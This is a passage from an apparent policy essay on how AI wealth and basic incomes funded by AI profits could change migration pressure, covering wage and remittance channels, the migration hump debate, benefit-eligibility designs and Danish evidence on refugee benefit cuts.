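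If many firms offer similar models, or free ones are nearly as good, competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running the models, and users keep most of the gain. The firms' owners then make less profit, and rich governments have less AI wealth to tax and share. The concern that a few countries will become rich enough to pay very large transfers therefore depends on AI companies, or the firms that supply their chips and computing power, keeping their prices well above cost.

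### Which gaps are measured

The gap in AI use is the best measured of the four, although the figures come from companies that sell AI and count users in different ways. Epoch AI estimates computing power from customs and sales records, and its figures show who owns the chips, not how much profit they earn. Productivity estimates are still based on what AI could do or how much time it appears to save. Murugan and colleagues, citing a 2025 review, accept that current data are too limited to compare AI's effects on wages and employment across countries.

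Forecasts that AI will widen or narrow differences in national income mostly concern output and jobs. They are a poor guide to how much any government could pay its residents from AI profits, since that also depends on how much profit is left after competition and whether the government can tax it.

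## How uneven AI wealth could change migration

Benefits paid from AI profits are only one way in which AI could affect migration. It may also change what people earn abroad and at home, and how many migrants employers want to hire. The table gives the likely effect of each channel on migration pressure towards rich countries:

| Channel | Effect on pressure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher wages in rich countries | Up | Strong on wages in general, one early study on AI |
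| Benefits that grow relative to wages | Up, if newcomers qualify | Reasoning only |
| Less demand for migrant workers | Down, except perhaps in care and similar work | Mixed, and mostly about robots |
| Service jobs lost in origin countries | Up, among people who can afford to leave | Reasoning only |
| Lower remittances | Unclear | Estimates of exposure to AI, none of actual losses |
| Higher incomes in poor countries | Disputed | Extensive, but from earlier kinds of growth |

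### Higher wages abroad

If AI makes workers in rich countries more productive and their pay rises as a result, more people elsewhere would gain from moving there. Wages clearly influence migrants, and they mattered more than benefits in both De Giorgi and Pellizzari's European data and the experiment with Ukrainian refugees. There is much less evidence on AI itself.

Giesing (2023), in *The Impact of Technological Change on Immigration and Immigrants*, compared 403 German counties in what she believed was the first study of how robots and AI affect immigration. She measured AI by the demand for AI skills in online job adverts. The share of German adverts asking for such a skill rose from about 0.4 percent in 2014 to 0.6 percent in 2020. Because a prosperous county might attract both AI firms and immigrants, she used demand for AI skills in Switzerland to isolate growth in demand that did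 not come from conditions in Germany.

More demand for AI skills brought in significantly more immigrants. But it lowered migrants' wages and raised their unemployment, while natives' wages rose. The losses fell on migrants in the industries least exposed to AI. Those industries were also taking in new arrivals, so newcomers may have been competing with earlier migrants for the same jobs.

These job adverts predate generative AI. They also show where firms were hiring people to build or run AI, so the result may not hold where AI replaces workers. It does fit earlier research from Switzerland, cited by Giesing, in which areas that adopted more information technology attracted more highly skilled immigrants.

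### Less demand for migrant workers

AI and robots could also do the work that migrants now come to do. That would lower p, the chance of having a job abroad in the expected-income formula, and make moving less attractive.

Danish firms appear to treat migrants and robots as alternatives. *Robots and Immigration*, which covers 1995 to 2019, found that firms adopted fewer robots where non-Western immigrants made up more of the population. A one-percentage-point rise in the migrant share lowered the probability of adopting robots by 7 percent, according to a summary by IZA, a German research institute. The researchers predicted each municipality's immigration from the nationalities living there in 1993, before robots were common, so the result is unlikely to have arisen because immigrants chose places with few robots.

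American farmers made a similar choice in the 1960s. When the US government ended the bracero programme, which had admitted Mexican farm workers, farm wages did not rise, partly because growers changed their technology or how much they produced. In both cases, employers were adapting to a change in migration. The evidence is weaker that cheaper machines reduce migration, which is the question for AI. Giesing found that robots lowered migrants' wages at every skill level in Germany but had no significant effect on how many people came.

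Recent arrivals may be more vulnerable to AI than to robots. AMES News' *Migrant jobs at risk from AI* (2026) reports an analysis by the economist Ian Pringle for an Australian settlement agency. He found that new migrants work mainly in entry-level, repetitive jobs, which he expects AI and robots to replace first. His forecast is based on the jobs migrants hold, not on measured job losses.

Ageing works in the opposite direction. *From Root Causes to Shared Gains* (Clemens 2025), a review of research on migration from poor countries, points out that without migration Italy and South Korea will have only 1.3 to 1.4 workers per retired person in twenty years. Michael Clemens, an economist at George Mason University, expects automation to help only for a time, because long-run growth depends on a supply of people with new ideas. That argument would be much weaker if AI could supply the ideas.

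A better reason to expect continued demand is that some customers want a person. The Center for Global Development suggests that as AI makes office work cheaper, more of the value may lie in jobs such as care and hospitality, where a person is part of the service. Rich countries might then want fewer migrants for warehouses and data entry but more for nursing homes, though nobody has estimated the net effect. The number who could come would depend heavily on language requirements and on whether employers recognised their qualifications.

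### Service jobs lost in origin countries

AI can add to migration pressure by making it less rewarding to stay. The person in the first section's example earns $15,000 at home and stays because moving would bring in $34,000, less than the $35,000 needed to make it worthwhile. If AI takes over the job and the best alternative at home pays $8,000, the amount needed falls to $28,000, and moving becomes worthwhile even though nothing has changed abroad.

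AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* describes how this could happen on a large scale. Many developing countries hope to move straight from farming to selling knowledge work to richer countries. That route would close if AI systems could do everything a remote worker does for less than workers in developing countries charge. Those affected would include call-centre staff and programmers in India and the Philippines. Many of them have savings, speak English and hold qualifications that a foreign employer might recognise, so they could leave more easily than most people in their countries. But the same AI would also do their work in rich countries, so they would have to find another occupation after moving.

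This channel is probably weaker in the poorest countries, because their workers do fewer of the tasks that AI can perform, as the World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* explains. But job losses in developing economies could still arrive before the gains in productivity because digital infrastructure there is poor, according to a study of 135 countries summarised in Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*.

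Clemens notes that sudden falls in income during a crisis or conflict can cause spikes in emigration. Nobody has yet measured whether job losses from AI have this effect. In South Asia, the industries most exposed to AI have so far been gaining foreign business.

### Lower remittances

Remittances are money that migrants send to people in their home country. According to Clemens, low- and middle-income countries received $685 billion in remittances in 2024, more than they got from foreign direct investment and development aid combined. AI could therefore hurt even a country with few office workers by taking jobs from its citizens abroad who send money home.

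Murugan and colleagues tried to measure this risk. For countries that depend on remittances, they adjusted their index of AI exposure to include the exposure of the countries the money comes from. Remittances exceed 10 percent of GDP in 19 of the countries they studied, and the adjustment raised exposure in 18 of them.

Tajikistan is the clearest case, with remittances of $6.8 billion in 2024, or 47.9 percent of GDP. Russia accounted for 79 percent of them in 2021, the latest year with a breakdown by country. Tajikistan's own exposure is 0.222, lower than that of about four-fifths of countries, while Russia's is 0.298 and Germany's is 0.333. The adjustment raises Tajikistan's figure to 0.300, equal to that of a country three-quarters of the way up the ranking. In Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, remittances are about a quarter of GDP, and more than 80 percent of them come from the United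 States.

The adjusted figure for Tajikistan looks high because it is almost exactly the average exposure of the countries that send the remittances. Giving that average a weight of 47.9 percent and Tajikistan's own exposure the remaining weight would give about 0.26.

Russia's average also includes bankers and office staff, while many Tajiks in Russia work on building sites, where current AI can do little. Their jobs may be much less exposed than the average job in Russia. Since exposure does not predict job losses, these estimates show which countries would suffer if migrants lost work, but not how likely they are to lose it.

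A fall in remittances could do large and lasting damage. If remittances to Tajikistan fell by a tenth, the country would lose income equal to nearly 5 percent of its GDP. Clemens describes a study of Philippine provinces after the 1997 Asian financial crisis, when exchange rates changed the value of migrants' earnings by different amounts depending on where they worked. The study found that a shock that raised remittances by 9.3 percent in the average province raised income from domestic sources by 5.7 percent two decades later. About a third of that gain came from better education. A fall in remittances might lower domestic income in a similar way.

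Migration could rise or fall. Families who lose remittances have more need to send someone abroad but less money to pay for the journey, and the relative who lost a job there can no longer help a newcomer find one.

### Rising incomes and the migration hump

AI may also make poor countries richer, and emigration from them could rise as a result, even though higher pay at home gives people more reason to stay. Middle-income countries have a larger share of their people abroad than the poorest countries do. Economists call this pattern the migration hump, because emigration first rises with income and then declines.

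*The Emigration Life Cycle* (Clemens 2020) compared emigration with income, using data on people living outside their country of birth between 1960 and 2019. When developing countries had a GDP of about $1,000 per person, adjusted for local prices, their emigrants averaged 4 percent of the population. At $10,000, they averaged 11 percent. The share living in rich countries rose even more, from 0.8 to 8.2 percent. Beyond $10,000 emigration declined, and by $40,000 it was back to about the level of the poorest countries.

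A comparison between countries cannot show what happens as one country gets richer, because countries also differ in other ways. Mexico, for example, may have more emigrants than Mali because it borders the United States. So Clemens also compared each country with itself over time. In countries with GDP per person below $10,000, a 10 percent rise in GDP per person went with a 3.5 percent rise in emigrants overall and a 7.4 percent rise in emigrants to rich countries. These increases are about a third smaller than the comparison between countries suggests.

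Clemens explains this with a model in which growth comes from better education. If schooling raises what a person can earn from $5,000 to $8,000 at home and from $25,000 to $35,000 abroad, the gain from moving grows from $20,000 to $27,000 even as pay at home rises. Higher pay at home would discourage emigration if nothing else changed, but development brings other changes. Child mortality falls before birth rates do, which produces an unusually large generation of young adults looking for work. People also leave farming for the cities and make more contacts abroad.

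To test whether the main reason is that more people can afford the journey, Clemens looked at emigration to the Americas between 1850 and 1914, when travel cost much more and governments imposed few restrictions. He found the same pattern and concluded that population growth, education and the move out of farming explained much of it. He found little sign that transport costs or entry barriers played a large part. But his 2025 review lists people's growing ability to pay the costs of migration as the first reason, so the importance of money remains unsettled.

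In *Higher economic growth in poor countries, lower migration flows to the OECD*, Benček and Schneiderheinze (2019) dispute that growth raises emigration. They found the usual migration hump when they compared countries, but argue that a few small countries, such as Cape Verde and Barbados, account for much of it. Poor countries also differ from richer ones in ways that growth cannot change. They are on average 4,700 kilometres from the nearest rich destination, compared with 3,900 for other developing countries, and 31 percent are landlocked, compared with 10 percent.

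They then followed 54 countries whose GDP per person stayed below $7,000, using yearly migration to 16 rich countries between 1980 and 2014. When they did not account for permanent differences between the countries, 1 percent higher GDP per person was associated with 0.8 percent more emigrants. When they compared each country only with itself over time, it was associated with about 0.5 percent fewer.

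The Correspondent's *How I ended up in a scientific spat about migration figures* reports that Clemens replied by pointing to countries where income had risen over several decades. Emigration had not fallen in the long run in any of those he graphed.

Part of the disagreement may come from the timescale. Benček and Schneiderheinze relate emigration to the previous year's GDP, so a recession that drives people abroad looks like evidence against the hump. Clemens measures the number of emigrants about once a decade, which smooths out recessions. Benček and Schneiderheinze anticipated this, so they also used five- and seven-year averages and report consistently negative estimates.

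Their main model also holds population constant, even though emigration in their data rises by about 1.6 percent for each 1 percent of population growth. If development increases emigration partly by producing more young adults, as Clemens believes, holding population constant removes some of the effect he describes. They got the same result per head of population, which partly answers the objection. Both sides still rely on correlations, since countries that grow quickly differ from those that do not.

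About two-thirds of the world's people live in countries below the peak of the hump, so it matters who is right. How AI raises incomes also matters. If AI tutors and new office jobs give young people skills that foreign employers want, Clemens's account predicts more emigration. If an AI tool improves a farmer's harvest and little else changes, the gap between pay at home and abroad narrows, and the main reason to expect more emigration is that the family can now afford it. The studies of past growth cannot distinguish between these cases.

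### When benefits outweigh wages

The expected-income formula can show how a country would look to a migrant if AI did much of the work there. The person in the example still needs more than $35,000 a year to gain from moving. Consider three ways in which AI might change the destination:

1. AI raises the wage to $60,000, and nothing else changes.
2. AI removes most low-skill jobs, so the chance of work falls from 80 to 20 percent. The government pays $30,000 to people without a job.
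3. AI removes the same jobs, but the government pays $30,000 to every resident as a basic income.

| | Expected from wages | Expected from payments | Total | Worth moving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $32,000 | $2,000 | $34,000 | No |
| AI raises wages | $48,000 | $2,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Jobs go, out-of-work benefit | $8,000 | $24,000 | $32,000 | No |
| Jobs go, basic income | $8,000 | $30,000 | $38,000 | Yes |

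If jobs disappeared and the out-of-work benefit stayed at today's $10,000, expected income would be only $16,000. Automation would then reduce migration pressure unless the country shared the proceeds. In this example, even the larger out-of-work benefit does not quite make up for the lost jobs, but the basic income does because people keep it when they find work.

Payments overtake wages as the larger part of expected income at a point that depends on p. For an out-of-work benefit, this happens when (1 − p)·b is greater than p·w. A basic income of g has to exceed only p·w. As a share of the wage, the payment must be greater than:

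| Chance of work | Out-of-work benefit | Basic income |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400% | 80% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% |

As long as most migrants can find jobs, no realistic out-of-work benefit comes close to wages as a reason to move. When only one in five can find work, a benefit worth slightly more than a quarter of the wage is enough to become a bigger reason to move than wages.

This is why the small effects that researchers measure today could mislead. At present, a given percentage rise in the wage is worth 16 times as much to the person in the example as the same rise in the out-of-work benefit. In the second scenario, a 10 percent rise in the benefit is worth $2,400 a year and a 10 percent rise in the wage only $800. In the third, a 10 percent rise in the basic income is worth $3,000. The person's attitude to money has not changed, but in both scenarios payments make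 up most of what the country offers. A researcher who studied this person today would find almost no response to benefits and might wrongly expect the same in an economy where most people live on transfers.

A basic income could also change who wants to come. Wages attract people who can work, while a payment to every resident is worth as much to a retired person or a carer as to an engineer. A couple with one earner would gain one wage but two basic incomes. If newcomers had to wait to qualify, though, the third scenario would offer them only $8,000 a year in the meantime.

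The scenarios are calculations whose results depend on the numbers assumed. The closest real case is still asylum seekers in Denmark, who appear to have responded to benefits more than other migrants did.

### Entry rules and the number who arrive

The main objection to all these channels is that governments decide how many people may enter. Suppose a country issues 100,000 work visas a year and 300,000 people apply. If AI wealth doubles the number of applicants to 600,000, the country still admits 100,000, and an applicant's chance of success falls from one in three to one in six.

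Far more people already want to move to another country than do. The polling company Gallup asks adults whether, ideally, they would like to move permanently to another country if they had the opportunity. *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low* (Ray and Pugliese) reports that 15 percent said yes in 2025, which amounts to about 900 million people. *Measuring Global Migration Flows using Online Data* (Chi, Abel and colleagues, 2025) used the locations of three billion Facebook users to estimate that 39.1 million people migrated in 2022. At that rate, it would take 23 years for everyone who wants to move to do so. Gallup's question mentions neither the cost nor the difficulty of moving, so many of those who said yes would never go even if they could.

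So far, AI wealth has not made people more eager to migrate. The share who would like to move to another country held at 16 percent from 2021 to 2024, then fell in 2025 to its lowest level in a decade. The United States leads in AI, yet the share of would-be migrants naming it as their first choice fell from 24 percent in 2007–2009 to 15 percent in 2025. The country does not yet share AI profits with its residents through a basic income, so these figures don't measure how people would respond if it did.

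Entry rules can change the number of arrivals quickly. International migration fell by 64 percent after the COVID-19 pandemic began, partly because many countries closed their borders, though the pandemic also destroyed jobs and stopped flights. US net migration fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025 as the government tightened immigration policy, according to census figures cited in Ray and Pugliese's *How Migration Could Reshape Populations and Labor Forces*.

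Governments sometimes restrict entry even when employers want more workers. According to an OECD report described by DW, the German broadcaster, political resistance cut labour migration while demand for it remained at a record high. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that lower immigration could leave the United States with up to 15.7 million fewer workers by 2035. If AI reduced the need for migrant labour, employers would have less reason to lobby for open borders, and restricting entry would do less economic harm.

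A large basic income would give governments a further reason to restrict entry. Ray and Pugliese report that if everyone could move as they wished, the adult population would grow by 225 percent in Canada and by 37 percent in the United States. If Canada paid its adults from a fixed pool of AI profits, that growth would cut each payment by more than two thirds. Immigration doesn't dilute wages in the same way, because new workers also add to output.

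Restrictions do not remove the pressure to migrate. Benček and Schneiderheinze cite research finding that stricter policies move some migration from legal to irregular routes. Others may apply for asylum because no other legal route is open to them. Whether AI wealth takes the form of higher wages or a basic income could affect which route people choose. Someone who enters illegally can often earn a wage but can seldom claim a benefit. Higher wages would therefore add to pressure on every route, while a basic income would mainly encourage people to seek legal status through visas, family reunion or asylum. This reasoning is also untested.

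Restrictions may also discourage people from wanting to come. In Honduras, the share of would-be migrants who named the United States as their first choice fell from 71 to 36 percent during 2025, as US policy became stricter. Survey answers about where people want to move therefore depend partly on the rules in place at the time.

The objection does not apply where people may move freely between countries. An EU country that paid a large basic income from AI wealth could attract people from poorer member states even if it admitted nobody from outside the Union.

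## Who should qualify for benefits, and when

A country that pays a large basic income can limit the migration this attracts by restricting who may enter or which residents receive the money. Both options exclude some people, and philosophers have argued for decades about whom a country may exclude. Governments have already tried most ways of restricting ordinary benefits.

### A choice between generosity and open borders

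The American philosopher Michael Howard set out the problem in *Basic Income and Migration Policy* (2004), after a friend remarked that supporters of basic income were ready to accept a "Fortress Europe" to make it work. His argument covers any generous benefit:

1. A basic income is just, and for now only national governments could run one.
2. A generous national basic income may attract migrants.
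3. That migration may make the scheme too expensive, or turn voters against it.
4. Egalitarians must therefore choose between a generous basic income with tight borders and more open borders with a basic income that is smaller, conditional or reserved for citizens.

Howard would prefer a worldwide basic income but starts from a national one because no global institution could collect and distribute the money. He is not fully convinced by this first step, and later wonders whether a global basic income is really more utopian than a national one, given how hard it would be to control migration into a country that had its own.

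One objection to the second step is that benefits have little effect on where people move. Howard accepts that most immigrants to the United States come for work, though he thinks benefits may keep them there if they fail to find it. Nava (2022), in *Making 'Universal Basic Income' Universal*, argues that extending an American basic income to permanent residents would hardly change migration. Most research on existing benefits supports him, but a basic income, unlike an out-of-work benefit, continues when someone takes a job. The objection is therefore strong against a payment of $1,000 a year and much weaker against one of $30,000.

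The third step combines a claim about cost with one about politics. Nava puts the cost of paying every adult US citizen $1,000 a month at $2.8 trillion a year. Adding the 9.2 million adult permanent residents would cost another $110 billion, or 4 percent more, not counting anyone the payment might attract. Howard quotes the political scientist Roswitha Pioch, who accepted that people greatly overestimated migration from eastern to western Europe but thought fear of it would still stop voters from supporting a basic income.

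Howard replies that a policy can be too unpopular for any politician to win an election with it (politically inexpedient) and still ask nothing of citizens that they could fairly refuse (politically reasonable). He cites an estimate that each native household in California paid $1,200 a year in extra taxes for services to immigrants, much of it for schooling the children of people without legal status. He thinks this may be a fair cost, because the children did not choose to be there. He would say the same of a basic income that attracted enough migrants to cost the average taxpayer a few hundred dollars a year.

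Supporters can use this distinction to decide whether to abandon an unpopular scheme or keep arguing for it, though it does not win votes. Howard thinks a country may limit immigration that would make its poorest citizens significantly worse off, but he gives no figure for how much would be too much.

Whether the fourth step describes a real moral conflict depends on how strong the case for open borders is. The political theorist Joseph Carens argues that people should be free to go where they want, that equal opportunity requires being able to move to where opportunities are, and that free movement would reduce inequality. James Woodward objects that large-scale migration would hurt low-paid workers and overload public services until citizens no longer supported a just society. Howard points out that the same reasoning would rule out redistribution within a country, since rich people resist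 that too.

Woodward also argues that existing obligations can outweigh the needs of outsiders, just as a parent's duty to their children may be a reason not to adopt ten more. Howard gives this argument some weight. Löffler (2021), in *Questioning the feasibility and justice of basic income accounting for migration*, cites the opposing view of Arash Abizadeh and colleagues that duties to a country's own low-skilled workers cannot justify keeping others out, even if immigration hurts those workers.

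Howard thinks the conflict would largely disappear if rich countries reduced poverty abroad in other ways, because few people would then need to migrate for money. Otherwise, migration may be the only way for poor people to get a share of the wealth. A country that kept all its AI wealth and also closed its borders would fail on both counts.

A national basic income could also make it harder to share with poorer countries later. The philosopher Hillel Steiner called it "justice among thieves", because poor people in the rich country would lose money if the scheme expanded to a poorer one. To avoid this, Howard proposes sharing future growth and leaving existing payments alone. Suppose a fund pays $100 billion a year to 10 million people, or $10,000 each. If the payout grows by 5 percent and the number of recipients by 2 percent, each person's payment still rises to $10,294. Payments fall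 only if the number of recipients grows faster than the payout.

### Five designs

The main options differ in whom they exclude and for how long:

| Design | Incentive to move | Cost | Wages | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | Little from the payment, though wages still attract people | Lowest | Foreigners have less power to refuse bad jobs | Foreign residents, perhaps for life |
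| Residence requirement | Low for short stays, high for long ones | Lower while newcomers wait | The same, until the wait ends | Recent arrivals |
| Contribution record | High for people who expect to work | Contributions cover part or all of it | Newcomers need a job quickly, even a bad one | Carers, disabled people and anyone who cannot find work |
| Gradual entitlement | Grows with the expected length of stay | Between immediate payment and a long wait | The gap between workers narrows each year | Recent arrivals, in part |
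| All residents, with tighter entry | Highest | Highest per newcomer, but fewer newcomers | All legal residents can refuse bad jobs | People refused entry, and those who enter illegally |

A delay matters less the longer someone plans to stay. The next table shows the total a migrant would receive from a basic income of $12,000 a year, ignoring interest. Gradual entitlement here means a tenth of the payment in the first year, two tenths in the second and so on. The last column assumes migrants become citizens after ten years.

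| Length of stay | Paid on arrival | Five-year wait | Gradual, over ten years | Citizens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $60,000 | $0 | $18,000 | $0 |
| 10 years | $120,000 | $60,000 | $66,000 | $0 |
| 20 years | $240,000 | $180,000 | $186,000 | $120,000 |

A five-year wait removes the whole benefit incentive to migrate for someone who plans to stay five years, but only a quarter of it for someone who plans to stay twenty. It also gives a migrant who loses a job in the fourth year a reason to stay until the wait ends. A waiting period could therefore reduce both arrivals and departures, so its effect on net migration is uncertain. Phasing in benefits avoids a sudden jump in entitlement, but it also rewards people for staying.

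### Two workers in the same job

Any rule that excludes some legal residents creates two classes of worker. Suppose the country taxes all earnings at 30 percent to fund the $12,000, and a citizen and a foreigner both clean offices for $24,000 a year:

| | Citizen | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Tax | −$7,200 | −$7,200 |
| Basic income | +$12,000 | $0 |
| Take-home income | $28,800 | $16,800 |

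The citizen receives more than they pay in tax if they earn less than $40,000, while the foreigner pays tax from the first dollar and gets nothing back. Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2010), in *Basic Income, Globalization and Migration*, consider this problem peculiar to basic income. Existing waiting periods mostly affect people without work, but a waiting period for basic income would also affect workers, whose take-home pay would depend on how long they had lived in the country.

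If AI profits funded the payment and the country did not tax wages, the citizen would have $36,000 and the foreigner $24,000. The gap would still be $12,000, but it would be less unfair because the foreigner would no longer be paying for the citizen's basic income.

Citizens with a basic income of $12,000 would still have more bargaining power than foreigners without one, because they could live on it for a while instead of taking a bad job. Howard expects pay for some jobs to fall, because citizens could afford to do them for less, and pay for dirty or dangerous jobs to rise, because citizens could refuse them. Foreigners would lose in both cases. In the first, they would earn the lower wage without a basic income to top it up. In the second, their willingness to work for less might prevent the rise. If citizens would now clean offices only for $32,000 but enough foreigners would do it for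 $24,000, employers would have no need to offer more.

Howard thinks this exploits migrants for the benefit of basic income recipients. He adds that it could attract migrants as well as deter them, since they would fill the jobs that citizens had given up.

Löffler's model gives a different result for wages. In it, a flat income tax funds the basic income, and everyone who receives the payment works less. If only citizens qualify, foreigners leave because they pay the tax and get nothing, so labour becomes scarcer and pre-tax wages rise. If all residents qualify, low-skilled immigrants arrive and push wages back down, and the overall effect on wages is unclear.

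In the model, both schemes would also shrink the tax base. Suppose that low-skilled workers earn $25,000 and high-skilled workers $75,000, and that one citizen and one foreigner at each skill level move. If all residents qualify, two low-skilled workers arrive and two high-skilled workers leave, so taxable earnings fall by $100,000. If only citizens qualify, one low-skilled citizen returns from abroad and the other three workers leave, so taxable earnings fall by $150,000. Excluding foreigners therefore saves money on payments but loses more tax revenue.

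Löffler assumes that equal numbers of each group move, so the model cannot predict how many people would move. It also compares countries with the same average income, and much of the result depends on the income tax. If AI profits funded the benefit, high earners would have no new tax to escape, and foreigners would not pay for a benefit they could not get. The risk to the budget would then be that AI companies move their profits abroad.

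The argument about wages depends on employers still needing people to do unpleasant jobs. If AI did those jobs too, foreigners without a basic income would have no wage either.

### Citizens only

The Gulf states come closest to a citizens-only scheme that does not depend on taxing wages. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates use oil and gas revenue to give citizens secure government jobs, help with housing and other benefits that most foreigners cannot get. Foreigners rarely become citizens, but they still come for the wages and make up almost nine in ten residents of Qatar and the Emirates.

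Excluding foreigners from benefits has protected citizens' benefits, but foreigners still come. It has also produced much of what Howard feared, with citizens concentrated in well-paid government jobs while foreigners build, clean and drive for far less. Another cause is that many migrants' visas depend on their employer, which makes it hard to leave a bad job.

Where migrants can become citizens more easily, limiting benefits to citizens gives them a reason to naturalize. Howard reports that applications for US citizenship rose dramatically after the 1996 welfare law cut legal immigrants' access to federal benefits. After the cuts, more immigrant families and fewer native families struggled to afford food. Congress later restored food stamps to some immigrants who had lost them.

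Howard argues that citizens-only payments are unethical because a country that admits people, lets them work and taxes them owes them the benefits of membership. Nava adds that permanent residents pay tax without being able to vote, and that excluding them would widen the wealth gap between them and citizens.

### Waiting periods and work records

Rules that favour established residents are much older than the modern welfare state. Van Parijs and Vanderborght trace them to Juan Luis Vives, who in 1526 advised towns to send poor strangers home with money for the journey, unless their home region was at war. Adam Smith described an English rule that required poor people to live in a parish for forty days before the parish owed them support. In the 1990s, Brasília made families from elsewhere in Brazil wait ten years for its guaranteed minimum income. A 2004 Brazilian law on a national basic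 income requires five years' residence, but only of foreigners.

Alaska tried gradual entitlement. The state invests part of its oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Under the original plan, each adult would have received $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959, so the first payment would have ranged from $50 for a recent arrival to $1,050 for someone who had lived there since statehood. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Alaska has since paid everyone who qualifies the same amount.

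To receive Alaska's dividend, everyone must have lived in the state for a full calendar year, and foreigners must also have permanent residence, refugee status or asylum. Nava's description of the dividend as open to all residents whatever their citizenship is therefore too broad. The payment is small and unpredictable. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill before the US Senate, it was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Few people would move to Alaska for that, so Alaska is a poor guide to how a large dividend would affect migration.

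The *Zobel* ruling protected Americans who moved from one state to another. National governments have more freedom to treat foreigners differently, as the 1996 law shows, but EU members have less. Pioch concluded that a member state with a basic income would have to pay it to citizens of every other member state. That is probably right for people with jobs, because EU law gives workers from other member states the same social and tax advantages as local workers. It is less certain for people without jobs, because a country may refuse them social assistance for the first three months, and for up to five years if they cannot support themselves. No member state has a permanent national basic income, so the courts have not had to decide how these rules would apply to one.

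EU law also protects some people from outside the Union. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Italy could not require non-EU citizens with long-term resident status to have lived there for ten years before claiming its minimum income.

Several European governments have nonetheless been making newcomers wait longer:

- In Britain, most migrants cannot claim benefits until they have permanent residence, usually after five years. In November 2025 the government proposed doubling the standard period to ten years and reserving benefits for citizens.
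- In Sweden, a government inquiry proposed in 2025 that newcomers should live in the country for five years before qualifying for a range of benefits, with a faster route for those who work.
- In Denmark, people have needed nine years' residence in the past ten to claim the full rate of cash assistance since July 2025. They also need two and a half years of full-time work in the same period. Others receive a lower rate.

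Howard would accept only a short residence requirement and explicitly rules out five or seven years.

The Danish and Swedish rules also consider a person's work record. Van Parijs and Vanderborght explain that migration does not threaten pure insurance, in which each worker's benefits match their contributions, because newcomers cannot take out more than they have paid in and high earners have no reason to leave. But such a scheme redistributes nothing, so it could not share AI wealth with people who have no wages. A looser work requirement could share that wealth, but if AI made jobs scarce, many newcomers could not meet it however long they stayed.

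### Paying every resident and limiting entry

A country can avoid creating two classes of legal residents by paying everyone it admits and admitting fewer people. Van Parijs and Vanderborght reluctantly prefer this approach. They call the choice between generosity to a country's own poor and hospitality to outsiders a "cruel dilemma", and argue that open borders could destroy existing redistribution before anything replaces it. They think generous national schemes need protection until richer and poorer countries can share income more widely.

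They concede that some people will enter illegally and later gain legal status. Howard worries more about the harm to migrants. He cites a count of more than 2,640 deaths linked to crossing the US border as enforcement increased. More Mexicans without legal status also settled permanently, because if they went home they would have to make the crossing again to return. Enforcement can therefore discourage migrants from leaving, just as a waiting period can.

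People who enter illegally would still work without a basic income, so the two-tier labour market would persist among the workers least able to complain. Tighter entry rules also wouldn't stop high earners from leaving. Van Parijs and Vanderborght hope that enough of them will stay out of attachment to their country and its welfare system.

### What reduced benefits did to refugees in Denmark

Start Aid, the Danish scheme that may have diverted some asylum seekers to other countries, was in effect a seven-year residence requirement with a reduced payment until then. It therefore offers evidence on how waiting affects people who come anyway. *Refugee Benefit Cuts* (Dustmann, Landersø and Andersen, 2024) compares refugees who gained residency just before 1 July 2002, and kept full benefits, with those who gained it just after. The government had proposed the cut only four months earlier, and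 asylum cases took 15 months on average, so people near the cutoff had applied before the proposal, and the benefit they received depended on when officials happened to finish their case.

The same economists examined the refugees' children in *Unintended Consequences of Welfare Cuts on Children and Adolescents* (2024). These are the main results from the two papers, with children's ages on gaining residency:

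| Outcome | Full benefits | Start Aid |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with a job in the first year | 10% | 20% |
| Adults with less than $750 a month after tax in the first year | 9% | 56% |
| Parents convicted of a crime committed in the first year | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Children aged 0–5 who went to preschool | 73% | 56% |
| Years of schooling, children aged 7–14 | 12.2 | 11.6 |
| Yearly earnings as young adults, children aged 7–14 | $13,600 | $10,100 |
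| Teenagers aged 14–18 convicted of a crime committed within five years | 16% | 28% |

The cut did get people into work sooner. But in the first year the average refugee earned only about $1,100 more and lost almost $9,800 in benefits. The effect on employment shrank to 7 percentage points in the second year, and among men it had disappeared after five or six years.

Many women left the labour force. Benefits required training and depended on household income, so when a husband found a job, his wife could lose her benefit and her reason to attend the training. A basic income has no means test, so it would not have this effect.

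The effect of the benefit cut depended heavily on whether jobs were available. The Danish government assigned refugees to municipalities almost at random, so Dustmann and colleagues could compare places with many low-skilled vacancies to places with few. In places with many vacancies, the cut raised men's employment by about 20 points in the first two years and by 10 points in years three to five. It had no statistically significant effect in places with few, and the estimate there was around zero by the third year. If AI removed much low-skilled work, most places might come to resemble those with few vacancies, and cutting newcomers' benefits would make them poorer without moving many more into jobs.

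Nearly all the extra crime among parents in the first year was theft from supermarkets, and women accounted for most of it. Teenagers committed more violent crime as well as more theft. When Denmark restored full benefits in 2012, men's employment fell by 8 to 10 percentage points and women's crime also fell. This supports the earlier results, although the comparison group was not as good.

Children who were under eight when their family gained residency also got lower grades at the end of compulsory school, by 0.18 of a standard deviation, which widened the existing gap with Danish children by about 40 percent. Poor parents paid reduced preschool fees, so the cost should not have kept their children out. Dustmann and colleagues therefore think families withdrew from Danish institutions, which is plausible, but they did not test this directly. They estimate that the cut produced a short-run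 gain of about $2,500 per family, because adults worked more, but a loss of about $12,000 once they included the later effects on children.

Start Aid reduced the income that families lived on. A country that made newcomers wait for an AI dividend but gave them ordinary social assistance in the meantime would probably do much less harm. The wait is most dangerous if the dividend replaces existing benefits.

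### Whom an AI dividend would cover

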